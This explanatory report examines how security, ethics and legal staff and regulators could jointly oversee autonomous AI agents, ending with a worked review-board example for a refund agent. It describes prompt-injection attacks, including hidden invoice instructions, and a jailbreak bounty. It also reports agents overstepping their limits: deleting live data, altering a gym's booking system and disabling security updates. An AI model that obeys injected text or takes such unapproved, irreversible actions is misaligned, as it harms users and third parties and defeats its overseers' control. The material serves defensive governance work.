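# Joint security, ethics and regulatory oversight of autonomous AI agents

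## What is an AI agent, and who oversees it now?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to find a better phone contract could fetch offers from a price-comparison site, choose one, authorise the switch, cancel the old contract and arrange payment of the cancellation fee from the user's bank account. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling, Manzini and colleagues, 2025) presented this as a near-future example. In autumn 2026, companies began offering consumer products of roughly this kind to a mass market.

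AI agents use real accounts and money, so a single failure can breach security, wrong someone and break the law at the same time. Large firms already employ people to handle each of these problems, usually in separate departments, and several kinds of regulator have powers over the same conduct.

Agent use is growing quickly, though the figures come mostly from sellers and surveys. Meta released a personal agent called Muse on September 8, 2026, and six weeks later its chief executive told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of them use it daily, most often for shopping, and that the average purchase is above $200. Among businesses, the growth is in large ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that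 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion say they are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

### From language model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes most deployments of such models as passive, meaning that they do not pursue goals on their own, keep a memory or act on the outside world without a person. Developers turn a model into an agent by building software around it that lets it do these things.

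Suppose a small building firm connects an agent to its mailbox and bank account and gives it the goal of paying suppliers' invoices on time. The software sends the model this goal, a list of the tools it can call and a record of what has happened so far. The model produces a next step, perhaps a search of the inbox for unread invoices. The software runs the search, adds the results to the record and calls the model again. Over the next few rounds, the model requests to open an attachment, requests to check the amount against an order, and then produces a payment instruction. This planning loop doesn't itself require a person, and it continues until the model reports that the task is complete or some limit stops it.

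The tools here are the mail search, the file reader and the bank's payment interface. Memory is the information the software stores for later runs, such as each supplier's usual bank details. Some systems also create other agents to handle parts of a task, which makes it harder to follow what happened.

The last part is permissions, which are the data, tools and actions that an agent's accounts allow it to use. People outside engineering overlook permissions more often than the other parts. A model may produce the words "transfer $9,000", but no money moves unless the agent's account can make the transfer. Much of the practical control over agents therefore lies in account settings, which a firm can change in minutes without changing the model.

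### Limits on what an agent can do

Least privilege is the security rule that an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. The invoice agent needs to read incoming bills and pay known suppliers up to a set amount. It doesn't need to delete mail or add new payees. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other government cyber agencies, is the fullest official advice on the subject. It describes a hypothetical organisation that ignores the rule. The organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only on the day it installs the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's privileges, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action runs under a trusted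 identity.

The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. An accounts program does the same few things every day, but people give agents loosely worded goals to avoid spelling out the steps, which makes it difficult to know in advance what a task will require. The agencies recommend granting access for short periods and particular sub-tasks, withdrawing it when the job ends, and starting with low-risk work.

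Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody writes text that an agent will read, in order to redirect what it does. It works because the model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in a document. A fraudster could send the building firm an invoice with a line in white type on a white page telling any AI system to pay a different account. Chhabra and colleagues call this indirect injection, since the attacker supplies content that the agent later processes; in direct injection, the attacker types to the agent. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot from mid-2025, through which an email could cause the assistant to send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains from prompt injection but does not prevent it.

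AI agents can also cause harm without an attacker. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST in January 2026, distinguishes the risks of hostile inputs and compromised models from a further risk, that a sound model under no attack takes actions that damage security. In August, Australia's ABC News reported a small example in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved this and that the agent could not undo it.

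The usual remedy for both problems is human approval, which means that at certain points an agent must wait for a person to agree before it acts. OpenAI calls its agents dots. In an example from its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (December 2026), a dot notices that a television its user bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Users also choose which apps to connect and what the agent may do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The six cyber agencies want approval before an agent takes any high-impact action or deletes logs or critical records. They also insist that the designer or operator, never the agent, decides when approval is necessary.

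It is hard to decide how often an agent should check with its user. Checking every step saves the user little work, but an agent that rarely checks will eventually do something damaging. Gabriel and colleagues describe a lawyer's assistant that circulates a legal brief for comment without recognizing that it should stay inside the firm. A single question would have prevented the leak, but the assistant had no way to distinguish that message from routine ones.

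Businesses seem to have become more cautious during 2026 about letting AI agents change live software without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a trade survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share of respondents who said they let agents make some of these changes with only automated checks, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Because these figures combine current practice with plans, they are little guide to how many agents now work without a human check. Such a large fall in one month may also partly reflect differences in who answered.

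### Developer, deployer and user

Several parties are involved in building a model and putting it to use. The developer is the firm that builds the model, the deployer is the firm that adapts it into a product or process, and the user is the person or firm that sets it to work. In the running example, an AI laboratory trains the model, an accounting-software company turns it into an invoice agent, and the building firm switches it on.

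Each of them controls something the others do not. The laboratory can train the model to resist injected instructions. The software company chooses the tools, the default permissions and the approval points. Only the building firm knows its suppliers and can decide whether to hand over the bank login. The six agencies divide their advice along similar lines, addressing most of the design advice to developers of agent systems and the advice on installing and running agents to "vendors and operators".

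The roles often overlap. Meta both develops and deploys Muse, and a bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both deployer and user. Other companies may also be involved. Zuckerberg told analysts that Muse's purchases run through the payment company Stripe, which had to raise credit limits in the first week because of the volume. When something goes wrong, the evidence may be scattered across these firms. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case in which several agents together wrongly approve a payment, and fragmented logs make it hard to find which component or design choice caused the error. Some of the people an agent affects, like the gym customer who lost a place in the queue, have no contract with anyone involved in producing it.

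### Who oversees agents inside a large firm

The building firm probably has nobody whose job is to oversee AI. If the accounting-software company is large, it has at least three groups of staff who could reasonably claim that job.

Security engineers ask how someone could make the agent do something unauthorised, and how much damage that would cause. They start with a threat model, a written account of likely attackers and their routes in. They then test the agent by red teaming, which means attacking it themselves in a controlled setting, and they monitor its logs once it is running. Security teams have unusually direct power to stop an agent, because they can refuse it an account, cut its connection to the bank or revoke its credentials for every customer within minutes. The six agencies want these teams to treat agents as part of ordinary cyber security, arguing that AI systems are IT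 systems and face many of the same threats. This is practical because the tools for managing identity and access already exist, but it also means that, by default, the people responsible for the agent are trained in keeping intruders out.

In an ethics review, staff from ethics or "responsible AI" teams assess whom a system may harm or treat unfairly and whether its use is justified, beyond what the law requires. For example, if a customer's cash runs short, the invoice agent could pay large suppliers first and leave one-person contractors waiting until the last permitted day, with no breach of security and perhaps no breach of law. A reviewer would look for this in an impact assessment, in tests that compare results for different groups, and in complaints from the people affected. A legal test alone leaves a gap. Gabriel and colleagues suggest, as a starting point, that an agent should do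 nothing that would be illegal for its user to do, but note that the law is sometimes silent or ambiguous, for instance when an anxious user asks an assistant for something close to a diagnosis. Ethics reviewers' power to stop a system varies more than that of the other two groups. Some firms let them refuse a launch, while at others they write advice that a product manager may ignore.

Legal and compliance staff ask whether a law, a contract or a regulator's rule forbids the agent's work or sets conditions on it, and who pays if it goes wrong. They rely on statutes, customer terms, records of who approved what, and the written impact assessment that EU data protection law requires before high-risk uses of personal data. They can refuse to sign off on a contract or a launch, and in regulated industries few managers will go ahead without their approval. Policy staff, who deal with governments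 and often sit in the same department, report on upcoming rules but seldom have a veto. In an early liability case, a tribunal in February 2024 held Air Canada to a discounted bereavement fare that its chatbot had wrongly offered a customer in November 2022. The chatbot could only make a promise, but an agent with access to the payment system could also have paid the refund before any lawyer saw the exchange.

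### Regulators whose powers can reach an agent

Most regulators have authority over a type of conduct or data, whatever software a firm uses. An agent that reads mail, spends money and sends messages can therefore fall under several regulators at once, which is called shared jurisdiction. The table applies this to the invoice agent and similar agents.

| Kind of regulator | What it can reach | An example |
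|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Reading and storing personal details in other people's emails | France's CNIL |
| Consumer and competition | False claims about the product; hidden steering towards particular sellers | US Federal Trade Commission |
| Financial | Authorisation and security of payments | UK Financial Conduct Authority |
| Communications | Automated calls and texts | US Federal Communications Commission |
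| Cybersecurity | Protection of systems and reporting of breaches, mainly in essential sectors | Germany's BSI |
| AI-specific | Duties of the developer of the underlying model | European Commission's AI Office |

An agent's business model can draw in a regulator that its technology alone would not. Osmonbekov reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. That fee gives consumer and competition authorities a reason to ask how the agent picks a shop. Some public bodies in this field have no power to compel anyone. NIST, for example, sought evidence from developers, deployers and security researchers to write voluntary guidelines.

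### Three levels of joint work

Proposals for "joint oversight" of agents can mean very different things, depending on who is supposed to work together.

Firms typically oversee their use of AI through a review board, a standing group from several departments that approves, refuses or sets conditions on the use of each system. Because its members all work for the firm, they can see confidential material, but the chief executive can also overrule them.

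Outside oversight of a firm includes testing or auditing of its systems or safeguards by outside evaluators, which are organisations independent of the developer, and incident reports to customers, other firms or the state. Gabriel and colleagues call for industry-wide incident reporting and for certification of agents before release. Outsiders have difficulty getting access to evidence because the firm holds most of it and usually decides how much to show.

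Joint work between public authorities ranges from shared advice to coordinated investigations. One example of shared advice is the guidance on agents that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1. Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States co-signed it, but all six work on cyber security. They tell organisations to define legal accountability for agents and to monitor them for bias, but do not specify which department should do either.

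## Why would securing an agent need more than security engineers?

The case for involving ethics reviewers and legal staff in securing agents rests on three claims: engineers can enforce a policy but have no special authority to write it, a control that protects one interest often damages another, and no firm in the supply chain both knows an agent's risks and controls them. Critics reply that ordinary engineering would have prevented most of the failures seen so far, and that when several departments share a duty, it is easy for none of them to take responsibility for it.

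### Who decides what an agent may do

In computing, a security policy divides the states a system can be in into authorised and unauthorised ones, and a security mechanism enforces this division. Entering an unauthorised state is a breach. A system is secure if it starts in an authorised state and can never enter an unauthorised one. This definition is precise but rather narrow, because it doesn't require the policy to authorise the right states.

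Suppose the building firm's invoice agent may pay listed suppliers up to $10,000. A $9,000 payment to the usual timber merchant is inside A, and a payment to a fraudster's new account is outside it. If the agent pays large suppliers first and keeps one-person contractors waiting, it also stays inside A, because no rule covers the order of payment, so the system still counts as secure.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) uses this definition to separate security from safety. It measures security against a policy that the system's owner writes, and safety against the risk that society will tolerate. On that reading, much of what AI companies and laws call safety only enforces limits that developers set for themselves. An engineer can truthfully report that the invoice agent is secure without having considered the contractors.

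The idea that a policy needs several authors is older than AI agents. In *Security Policies*, a survey of policy models, Anderson, Stajano and Lee describe a policy as a way for designers, domain experts and implementers to communicate. Bishop (2003) adds that technical mechanisms do not suit every policy. For example, a university that bans music files on its students' computers can scan for them, but clever students can evade the scan.

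*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent's least-privilege policy depends on its task. One shortcut is to have a second language model work out the policy for each task, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) finds this unsatisfactory because nothing guarantees that the model's answer grants the least privilege. By contrast, engineers can in principle verify a conventional enforcement component against an exact specification.

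A more promising method starts from policies that people have already written. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to translate policy documents into rules in Cedar, a formal language. An ordinary rule engine then checks each of the agent's actions against those rules. On MedAgentBench, a test for medical agents, the translated rules covered substantially more of the written policy than the hand-coded rules of earlier work. Better translation makes the original document matter more, because the engine won't enforce anything the document omits.

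Many of the harms researchers describe involve only permitted actions. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) lists agents with legitimate access that retrieve information they don't need or pass data to unsuitable outside tools. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a real case. In spring 2026, the founder of a technology company disclosed that its agent had deleted live business data while trying to "fix" a problem. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands, but its permissions still allowed them.

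Any competent engineer could have removed the permission to delete, but in the contractors' case somebody would first have to tell the engineer that the order of payment matters.

An agent's owner, rather than an ethics or legal department, could write its permission policy. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works. The study put 113 people without software backgrounds in charge of an agent for a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, another had a model review the actions automatically, and the rest set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

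The people who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than the automated review. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask," which put off the decision, and later approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

This was a small simulation, and it can't show which feature caused the gap because the three designs differed in several ways. It suggests that having authority over a policy doesn't guarantee that someone will write a good one. Yan did not test rules written by lawyers or ethics reviewers, so the experiment weakens the case for leaving the policy to owners but doesn't show that specialists would do better.

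### Controls that collide

Even with a good policy, the measures that enforce it can conflict with each other. The table lists five such conflicts and what each group of staff would contribute to resolving them.

| Conflict | Security engineers know | Ethics reviewers know | Legal and policy staff know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging against holding little personal data | Which records an investigator needs to reconstruct an attack | Whose private details end up in the logs, including people who never chose to use the agent | How long the firm may keep the logs and who can demand them |
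| Frequent human approval against reviewer fatigue | Which actions the firm can reverse | Whom a careless approval would hurt | Which decisions legally require a person |
| Identifying agents against user privacy | How to tie an action to one agent | What others could infer from an identifier that follows a user around | When an identifier counts as personal data |
| Publishing flaws against keeping them secret | How easily an attacker could use the details | Who stays exposed without a warning | Whom the firm must notify, and when |
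| Sharing information between agents against confidentiality | Which channels leak | What people expected when they gave the information | Which contracts and laws limit its use |

Logging is the clearest example. The six agencies advise firms to record user prompts, tool calls, memory interactions and internal reasoning, but EU data protection law bars firms from holding more personal data than their purpose requires. The invoice agent reads email, so its full log would include suppliers' bank details and perhaps a contractor's explanation that an invoice is late because of illness. Engineers can mask such details or delete them early, but they need advice on how long a customer has to bring a claim and which details the firm should not keep at all.

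Human approval also burdens the people who give it. In Yan's study, people who approved every action answered 18 prompts in one simulated day. Standing rules cut this to 10.9 on average, but didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, including the time to write the rules. The agencies suggest sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so that people review only those that matter. An engineer can check reversibility by finding out whether the bank will recall a payment, but most engineers don't know how badly a missed payment would hurt a sole trader.

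The same agencies want every agent to have its own cryptographic identity. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that an agent without one can cheat a trading partner and return under a different name. But a lasting identifier could also let shops link everything a user's agent has bought. Credentials that expire quickly would make such tracking harder, though Reid and colleagues note that constant reissuing doesn't suit long-running agents well.

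Agents that work together also have to exchange information. Reid and colleagues report that agents routinely disclose private context even when told to withhold it, for instance by relaying when a third party is free. The leak builds up over many messages, so a filter that checks each message separately only partly prevents it.

Industrial plants have faced a similar conflict. Locking an account after several wrong passwords is standard security practice because it stops attackers from guessing. In a control room it can be dangerous, since an operator who mistypes a password during an emergency could lose access to the controls that make the plant safe. In 2013, the international standard IEC 62443-3-3, which sets security requirements for industrial control systems, prohibited locking accounts needed for essential functions, even temporarily. A plant can protect those accounts in other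 ways, such as controlling who enters the room.

Writing the rule required knowledge of both password attacks and plant emergencies, which supports the argument for joint work. The support is modest, because engineers can supply both kinds of knowledge and a plant can now apply the rule without bringing a group together.

For AI agents, the agencies recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from the same tradition. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid, map who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each control action could cause a loss if it came at the wrong time or not at all. A security version also considers deliberate attacks. For the invoice agent, the list of losses could include "money goes to a fraudster" and "a small supplier goes unpaid", so one analysis would cover both. The agencies offer no worked example for an AI agent.

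### Knowledge and control in different firms

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the gap between companies is larger than the gap between departments within one company. Their work comes from a Microsoft-funded law research project at Queen Mary University of London.

Some argue that regulation holds a firm responsible because the firm can foresee and control the risks of its activity. An agent weakens both assumptions. The user sets the goal, but the agent chooses the means. It may recruit unreliable sub-agents, favour its user over the user's customers, or break through constraints, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Comparing an agent to an employee helps only a little, because agents make different mistakes from people and cannot reliably explain them.

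The available knowledge about an agent is split among its developer, deployer and user. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how anyone will use it. The deployer often has less technical skill than the developer. The user understands the job best but knows the least about the model. A supplier may not warn others down the chain because it treats the information as confidential or doesn't know it has created a risk. Some risks arise only when the parts are combined. Reed and colleagues call the result "accountability fragmentation", in which it makes little sense to place the whole duty on any single firm. Regulators still mostly place it on the user.

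The paper traces the problem through four regulatory regimes, of which data protection law looks the strictest. A firm that decides why and how to process personal data must achieve lawful outcomes and be able to prove it, and choosing to use an agent counts as such a decision. After an automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the Dutch tax authority tried to escape this responsibility by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator dismissed the argument.

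UK financial regulation also requires firms to achieve certain outcomes, and it makes senior managers personally answerable for them. In practice, both regimes are less strict than they appear, because regulators publish guidance and go easier on firms that follow it. According to Reed and colleagues, the real standard is closer to due diligence. The Mills Review, which the Financial Conduct Authority published in 2026, acknowledged that the regulator may be unable to find a party responsible for the outcomes of AI decisions.

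The rules for online platforms require care and skill in limiting harmful content, but they are designed for content that users supply. As a result, when the UK regulator Ofcom investigated the platform X, it could examine how X dealt with illegal AI-generated images that users might encounter, but its powers did not cover the standalone Grok service's creation of such images.

The EU AI Act applies further up the supply chain, but it mainly prescribes procedures. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, yet they cannot predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. A bank that uses a high-risk system must follow its instructions, supervise it, keep logs and suspend it if danger appears. A regulator can confirm that the developer and the bank did all this and still not know whether the agent is safe.

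Careful monitoring can create evidence of a firm's own breaches, which a firm that checks little could plausibly say it didn't know about. Reed and colleagues give the example of a bank that finds bias through monitoring that its financial regulator requires. The finding could put the bank in breach of financial rules, data protection law and the AI Act at once. Lawyers may therefore have reason to resist the logs that security engineers want, so disputes over logging can involve liability as well as privacy.

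The proposed remedies extend oversight to suppliers. UK financial rules already require firms that outsource computing to get certain promises from the supplier, including that it will give auditors access and disclose developments that could affect the service. Cloud companies responded by offering special terms to financial customers. AI suppliers will probably resist making similar promises because they can't predict what an agent will do. Regulators could also supervise the largest suppliers directly, require agents to perform at least as well as a person would, and obtain logs while a system is running instead of after a failure.

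This is legal analysis and doesn't measure how often missing information causes harm. Still, of the three claims, it is the hardest for one company's engineers to answer, because they cannot inspect another company's model. A lawyer can write a clause that entitles the user to test results, but someone with technical knowledge has to decide which tests to ask for and interpret the results.

Contracts cannot deal with every failure. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments where an agent interacts with unknown parties on the internet. In open environments, no party has the authority to issue identities to every agent, and no operator can stop a failure from spreading across services that others run. Harm can also come from many individually reasonable actions, leaving a victim with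 no decisive contributor to pursue.

### Which risks could engineers settle alone?

The six cyber agencies' guidance is a rough check on these arguments because it lists in detail many things that can go wrong. Its five categories of risk are privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies state no totals, but their headings name 15 separate risks in four of the categories and do not subdivide design and configuration. The advice consists of 108 bulleted practices: 14 on designing agents, 34 on developing them, 23 on deploying them and 37 on operating them. A closing chapter on future risks adds 14 more.

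Besides least privilege and human approval, the agencies mainly recommend extending an agent's autonomy in stages and using overlapping controls in case one fails. They also advise organisations to ask whether they need an agent for the job, or whether they could simplify or drop the process. Until standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency.

Engineers could handle design and configuration almost alone. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent uses another company's scheduling tool, and the system checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over the tool, uses the old permission to reach customer accounts, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions on every request and separating the agents would block most of this attack, and neither step raises a difficult question of fairness or law.

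Privilege risks are similar, once somebody has said what the task requires. Most structural risks, which arise from the connections between agents, tools and data, are similar too. For example, a small planning flaw might cause agents to hand the same task back and forth until the system overloads. Engineers can limit this with caps and isolation, but they would need help from purchasing or legal staff if the faulty part belongs to a supplier.

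Behavioural risks fall only partly within security engineers' expertise. NSA (2026), the US National Security Agency's announcement of the guidance, places goal misalignment, deceptive behaviour and unexpected capabilities in this category. Engineers can test for all of these, and any of them would recognise that an agent shouldn't disable security updates to improve uptime. Such shortcuts are harder to spot in other work. An agent that closes insurance complaints quickly by discouraging claimants may look successful to anyone who doesn't know what the complaints process is for.

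Accountability is easier to divide between engineers and others. Engineers can build a single log of what several agents did, but they have no authority to decide which company pays for a mistaken transfer or which manager is responsible for it. The agencies tell organisations to settle both questions in writing.

On a generous count, only about ten of the 108 practices call for a decision outside engineering. The proportion would probably be higher if data protection or consumer authorities had helped write the list. But several of the ten come before the technical work, such as deciding who owns the risk and which actions need a person's approval. Engineers need to know which actions those are to configure an approval gate.

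### The case for engineering first

A sceptic could accept all of this and still think joint review is a distraction, because many agents lack basic protection. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a count of 42,665 exposed installations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, of which 93.4% had flaws that let outsiders bypass the login. An ethics reviewer would add nothing to fixing those flaws. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. A technical lock on the database would have prevented this regardless of any committee's decision.

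Engineers also have measured results. A system described by Uchibeke, whose company APort develops it, places a gate between an agent and its tools. When the model requests an action, the gate pauses it and checks it against a signed file of what the agent may do, such as make payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. The gate then allows or blocks the action and signs a record of the decision. If it cannot reach its rules, it blocks the action. The check takes a median of 53 milliseconds. It uses no language model, so an attacker who persuades the agent still has to get past fixed rules.

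To test it, Uchibeke offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into forbidden actions. Attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, while a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a gate that also checks where the details of a request came from. It can block a payment whose purpose matches the user's wishes if the recipient's account appears only in an untrusted document. The invoice with hidden white text would have relied on such an account.

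The sceptic also objects that sharing approval can leave responsibility unclear. If security, ethics and legal staff all approve an agent, each can assume that another has checked the dangerous part. Reed and colleagues cite Ofcom's review of the first year of online safety risk assessments, which found that many platforms had not clearly identified who was responsible for the assessment. Shared control could also be slow, and an engineer who sees an agent emptying an account should be able to stop it without first finding two colleagues.

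These are good reasons to put engineering first, but securing an agent still requires other expertise. A trial that rewards attackers shows how much abuse a strict policy stops, but a company would also want to know how much legitimate work the policy blocks. Uchibeke acknowledges that the gate does not defend against authorised actions with unintended side effects, so it would let the invoice agent make the contractors wait. The gate would also enforce a $5,000 limit exactly, but someone still has to decide what the limit should be.

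Advocates of joint work have much less evidence of their own. Abuadbba and colleagues argue that no single discipline can solve agents' security problems, which they divide into four layers: the agent's software and permissions, its communication with others, its beliefs and goals, and its compliance with law and ethics. They describe the framework as conceptual and say it still needs metrics and tools. The rest of this work does not compare companies that consult ethics and legal staff with companies that leave agents to engineers, either.

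Joint work is justified only in a limited form. People who understand the affected customers, the law and the suppliers' contracts help write the policy before launch, one named person makes the final decision, and engineers keep the power to stop the agent without asking permission. Either a review board or a single manager who knows whom to consult could organise the policy writing.

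## How would a company review board decide what an agent may do?

A review board uses what each department knows about an agent to limit what the agent is permitted to do. The board first registers the agent and assigns it a risk level. It then collects evidence from each department and approves the agent, approves it with conditions, or refuses it. Engineers turn the conditions into technical limits and monitor the agent, and certain events trigger another review.

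In this invented example, a British online shop wants an agent to handle its refunds, about 2,000 a day. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether the shop owes a refund and, if so, pays it.

### Registering the agent and sorting it by risk

A board can't review agents it doesn't know about, so the first step is a register of them. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for business leaders, suggests that executives ask their staff whether they can list every running agent, trace what each one did in the last 24 hours, and revoke any agent's access within minutes. The guide also recommends naming a person who is accountable for each agent, and limiting the agent's access to its own project rather than everything its owner can see.

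Like the six cyber agencies, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends that each agent have its own identity, which the firm may need to tie to a person, a department or a supervising agent (*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A service manager at the shop who can refund up to £500 could not let the agent refund £600.

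A fuller register also records what could go wrong. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework by three IBM employees, lists every tool an agent can use and matches each one to risks from a catalogue of AI risks. For a healthcare agent, it matches access to patient records with the risk of leaking identifiable data. The refund agent's register would link customer messages to prompt injection, order records to privacy, and payments to fraud. It should also include refusals, because turning down a valid claim wrongs the customer even though no money moves.

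Sorting cases by risk keeps minor ones away from the full board. IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact and likelihood. Impact is greater if the agent works where errors do serious harm, has access to sensitive data or outside systems, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. Errors are more likely if the agent chooses its own steps or has a complex task, and exposure to outside systems makes attacks more likely. The board should review the refund agent because it moves money and reads text from strangers, but probably doesn't need to review an agent that summarises internal meetings.

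The same agent can do harmless and dangerous things, so a firm may do better to sort actions than agents, as the six cyber agencies suggest. IMDA added case studies to its framework in May 2026, and Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* summarises several. The law firm's head of technology contributed to the update. In one case, the automation company Dayos built an agent for internal IT requests and sorted each type of request by severity, reversibility and how feasible human oversight would be. The agent resets passwords by itself, and the company audits those resets every two weeks. For moderately serious problems, it proposes a fix and waits for a person to approve it. It cannot change anyone's permissions.

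### What each department submits

The product team submits test results. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, asks for approval when it should, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and handles errors. The team should test the whole workflow, because a correct final answer can hide a dangerous step. It should repeat the tests many times, since an agent may respond differently to the same request.

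Security engineers bring a threat model and the results of their red teaming. IMDA suggests they also use taint tracing, which means mapping every route untrusted data can take through a system. At the shop, they would follow a customer's message from the inbox to the payment tool and look for places where hidden instructions could change the amount or the recipient.

Legal staff set out what the shop owes its customers, whatever software it uses. In its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) names refunds as one use of agents and warns businesses that they are responsible if an agent does something illegal. *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, a summary by the law firm RPC, explains that customers have the same rights whether they deal with a person or an agent. The CMA expects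 firms to test and monitor their agents, disclose that they use them, and fix problems promptly.

Ethics reviewers examine who the agent's decisions might harm. They could take a sample of past claims, have experienced staff decide each one, and compare those decisions with the agent's. If the agent wrongly refuses more claims from customers who write poor English, an overall accuracy figure could hide the problem.

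Khan and colleagues recommend combining the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One claim in the shop's safety case might be that a fraudster could get no more than £10,000 before somebody stops the agent. The evidence would include the payment limits and a drill that measured how quickly staff notice an attack. This format helps board members find the weakest part of the argument.

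The written record also has legal value. Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), another law firm's guide, advises companies to document their risk assessment and controls because a regulator may later ask whether they acted reasonably. Without those documents, a company may appear to have considered the risks only after an incident.

Some risk will remain after all this, and the board has to decide whether it is tolerable. Any conditions it attaches to approval should be specific enough for engineers to enforce. "Monitor large refunds carefully" is too vague, but engineers can set the payment system to "pay no more than £50 without a person's approval".

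### Choosing the refund agent's limits

The shop's board must choose an approval limit, the amount above which a person must agree before the agent pays. Sales records show that 10% of refunds exceed £50. With a £50 limit, staff would have to approve 200 refunds a day, which would take 6 hours 40 minutes at two minutes each. Only 3% exceed £100, so a £100 limit would reduce this to 60 approvals and two hours of work.

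The higher limit also increases what the shop could lose. Suppose engineers cap the agent at 50 automatic refunds an hour, and the security team needs four hours to detect abuse. A fraudster who gained control of the agent could obtain 200 refunds in that time. The maximum loss would be £10,000 with the £50 limit per refund and £20,000 with the £100 limit.

The board can compare these costs if finance staff supply a wage. At £15 an hour, the higher limit saves £70 a day, so it would take about 143 days to save the extra £10,000 that one attack would cost. The higher limit makes financial sense only if the shop expects such attacks less than once every 143 days or so. The frequency of attacks is the hardest number to estimate because a new agent has no history.

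An operations manager would notice that the cap is too low for ordinary demand. With a £50 limit, 1,800 refunds a day need no approval, which is 75 an hour even if they are spread evenly over 24 hours. A cap of 50 an hour allows only 1,200 a day. If staff handled all the day's other refunds, those 800 would take them 26 hours 40 minutes, whichever approval limit the board chose. The shop could instead double the cap to 100 an hour and halve the detection time to two hours. That would let ordinary refunds through without changing the maximum losses, but the security team would have to show that it can detect abuse that quickly.

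The maximum also holds only if the abuse is large enough to trigger an alarm. Five false £50 refunds an hour, hidden among 75 real ones, would cost £6,000 a day and might go on for weeks. A person who has approved 150 refunds in a row may also stop reading them properly, partly from fatigue and partly from automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right. IMDA recommends auditing whether human approval still works. The shop could do this by adding some false claims to the queue and counting how many its staff approve.

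| Figure | Who supplies it | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refunds and shares above each limit | Operations staff, from sales records | Reliable until fraudsters learn the limit and claim just below it |
| Minutes per approval | Customer service managers, by timing staff | Faster approvals may mean less careful ones |
| Cap on automatic refunds | Engineers | Exact if the payment system enforces it |
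| Time to detect abuse | Security engineers, from drills | Better for sudden attacks than for slow ones |
| Staff costs and the loss the shop can absorb | Finance staff | The costs are known, but the acceptable loss is a judgement |
| Refunds the law requires and when they are due | Legal staff | Clear in routine cases, less so in disputes |
| Wrongful refusals by customer group | Ethics reviewers, from rechecked claims | Depends on the size and quality of the sample |

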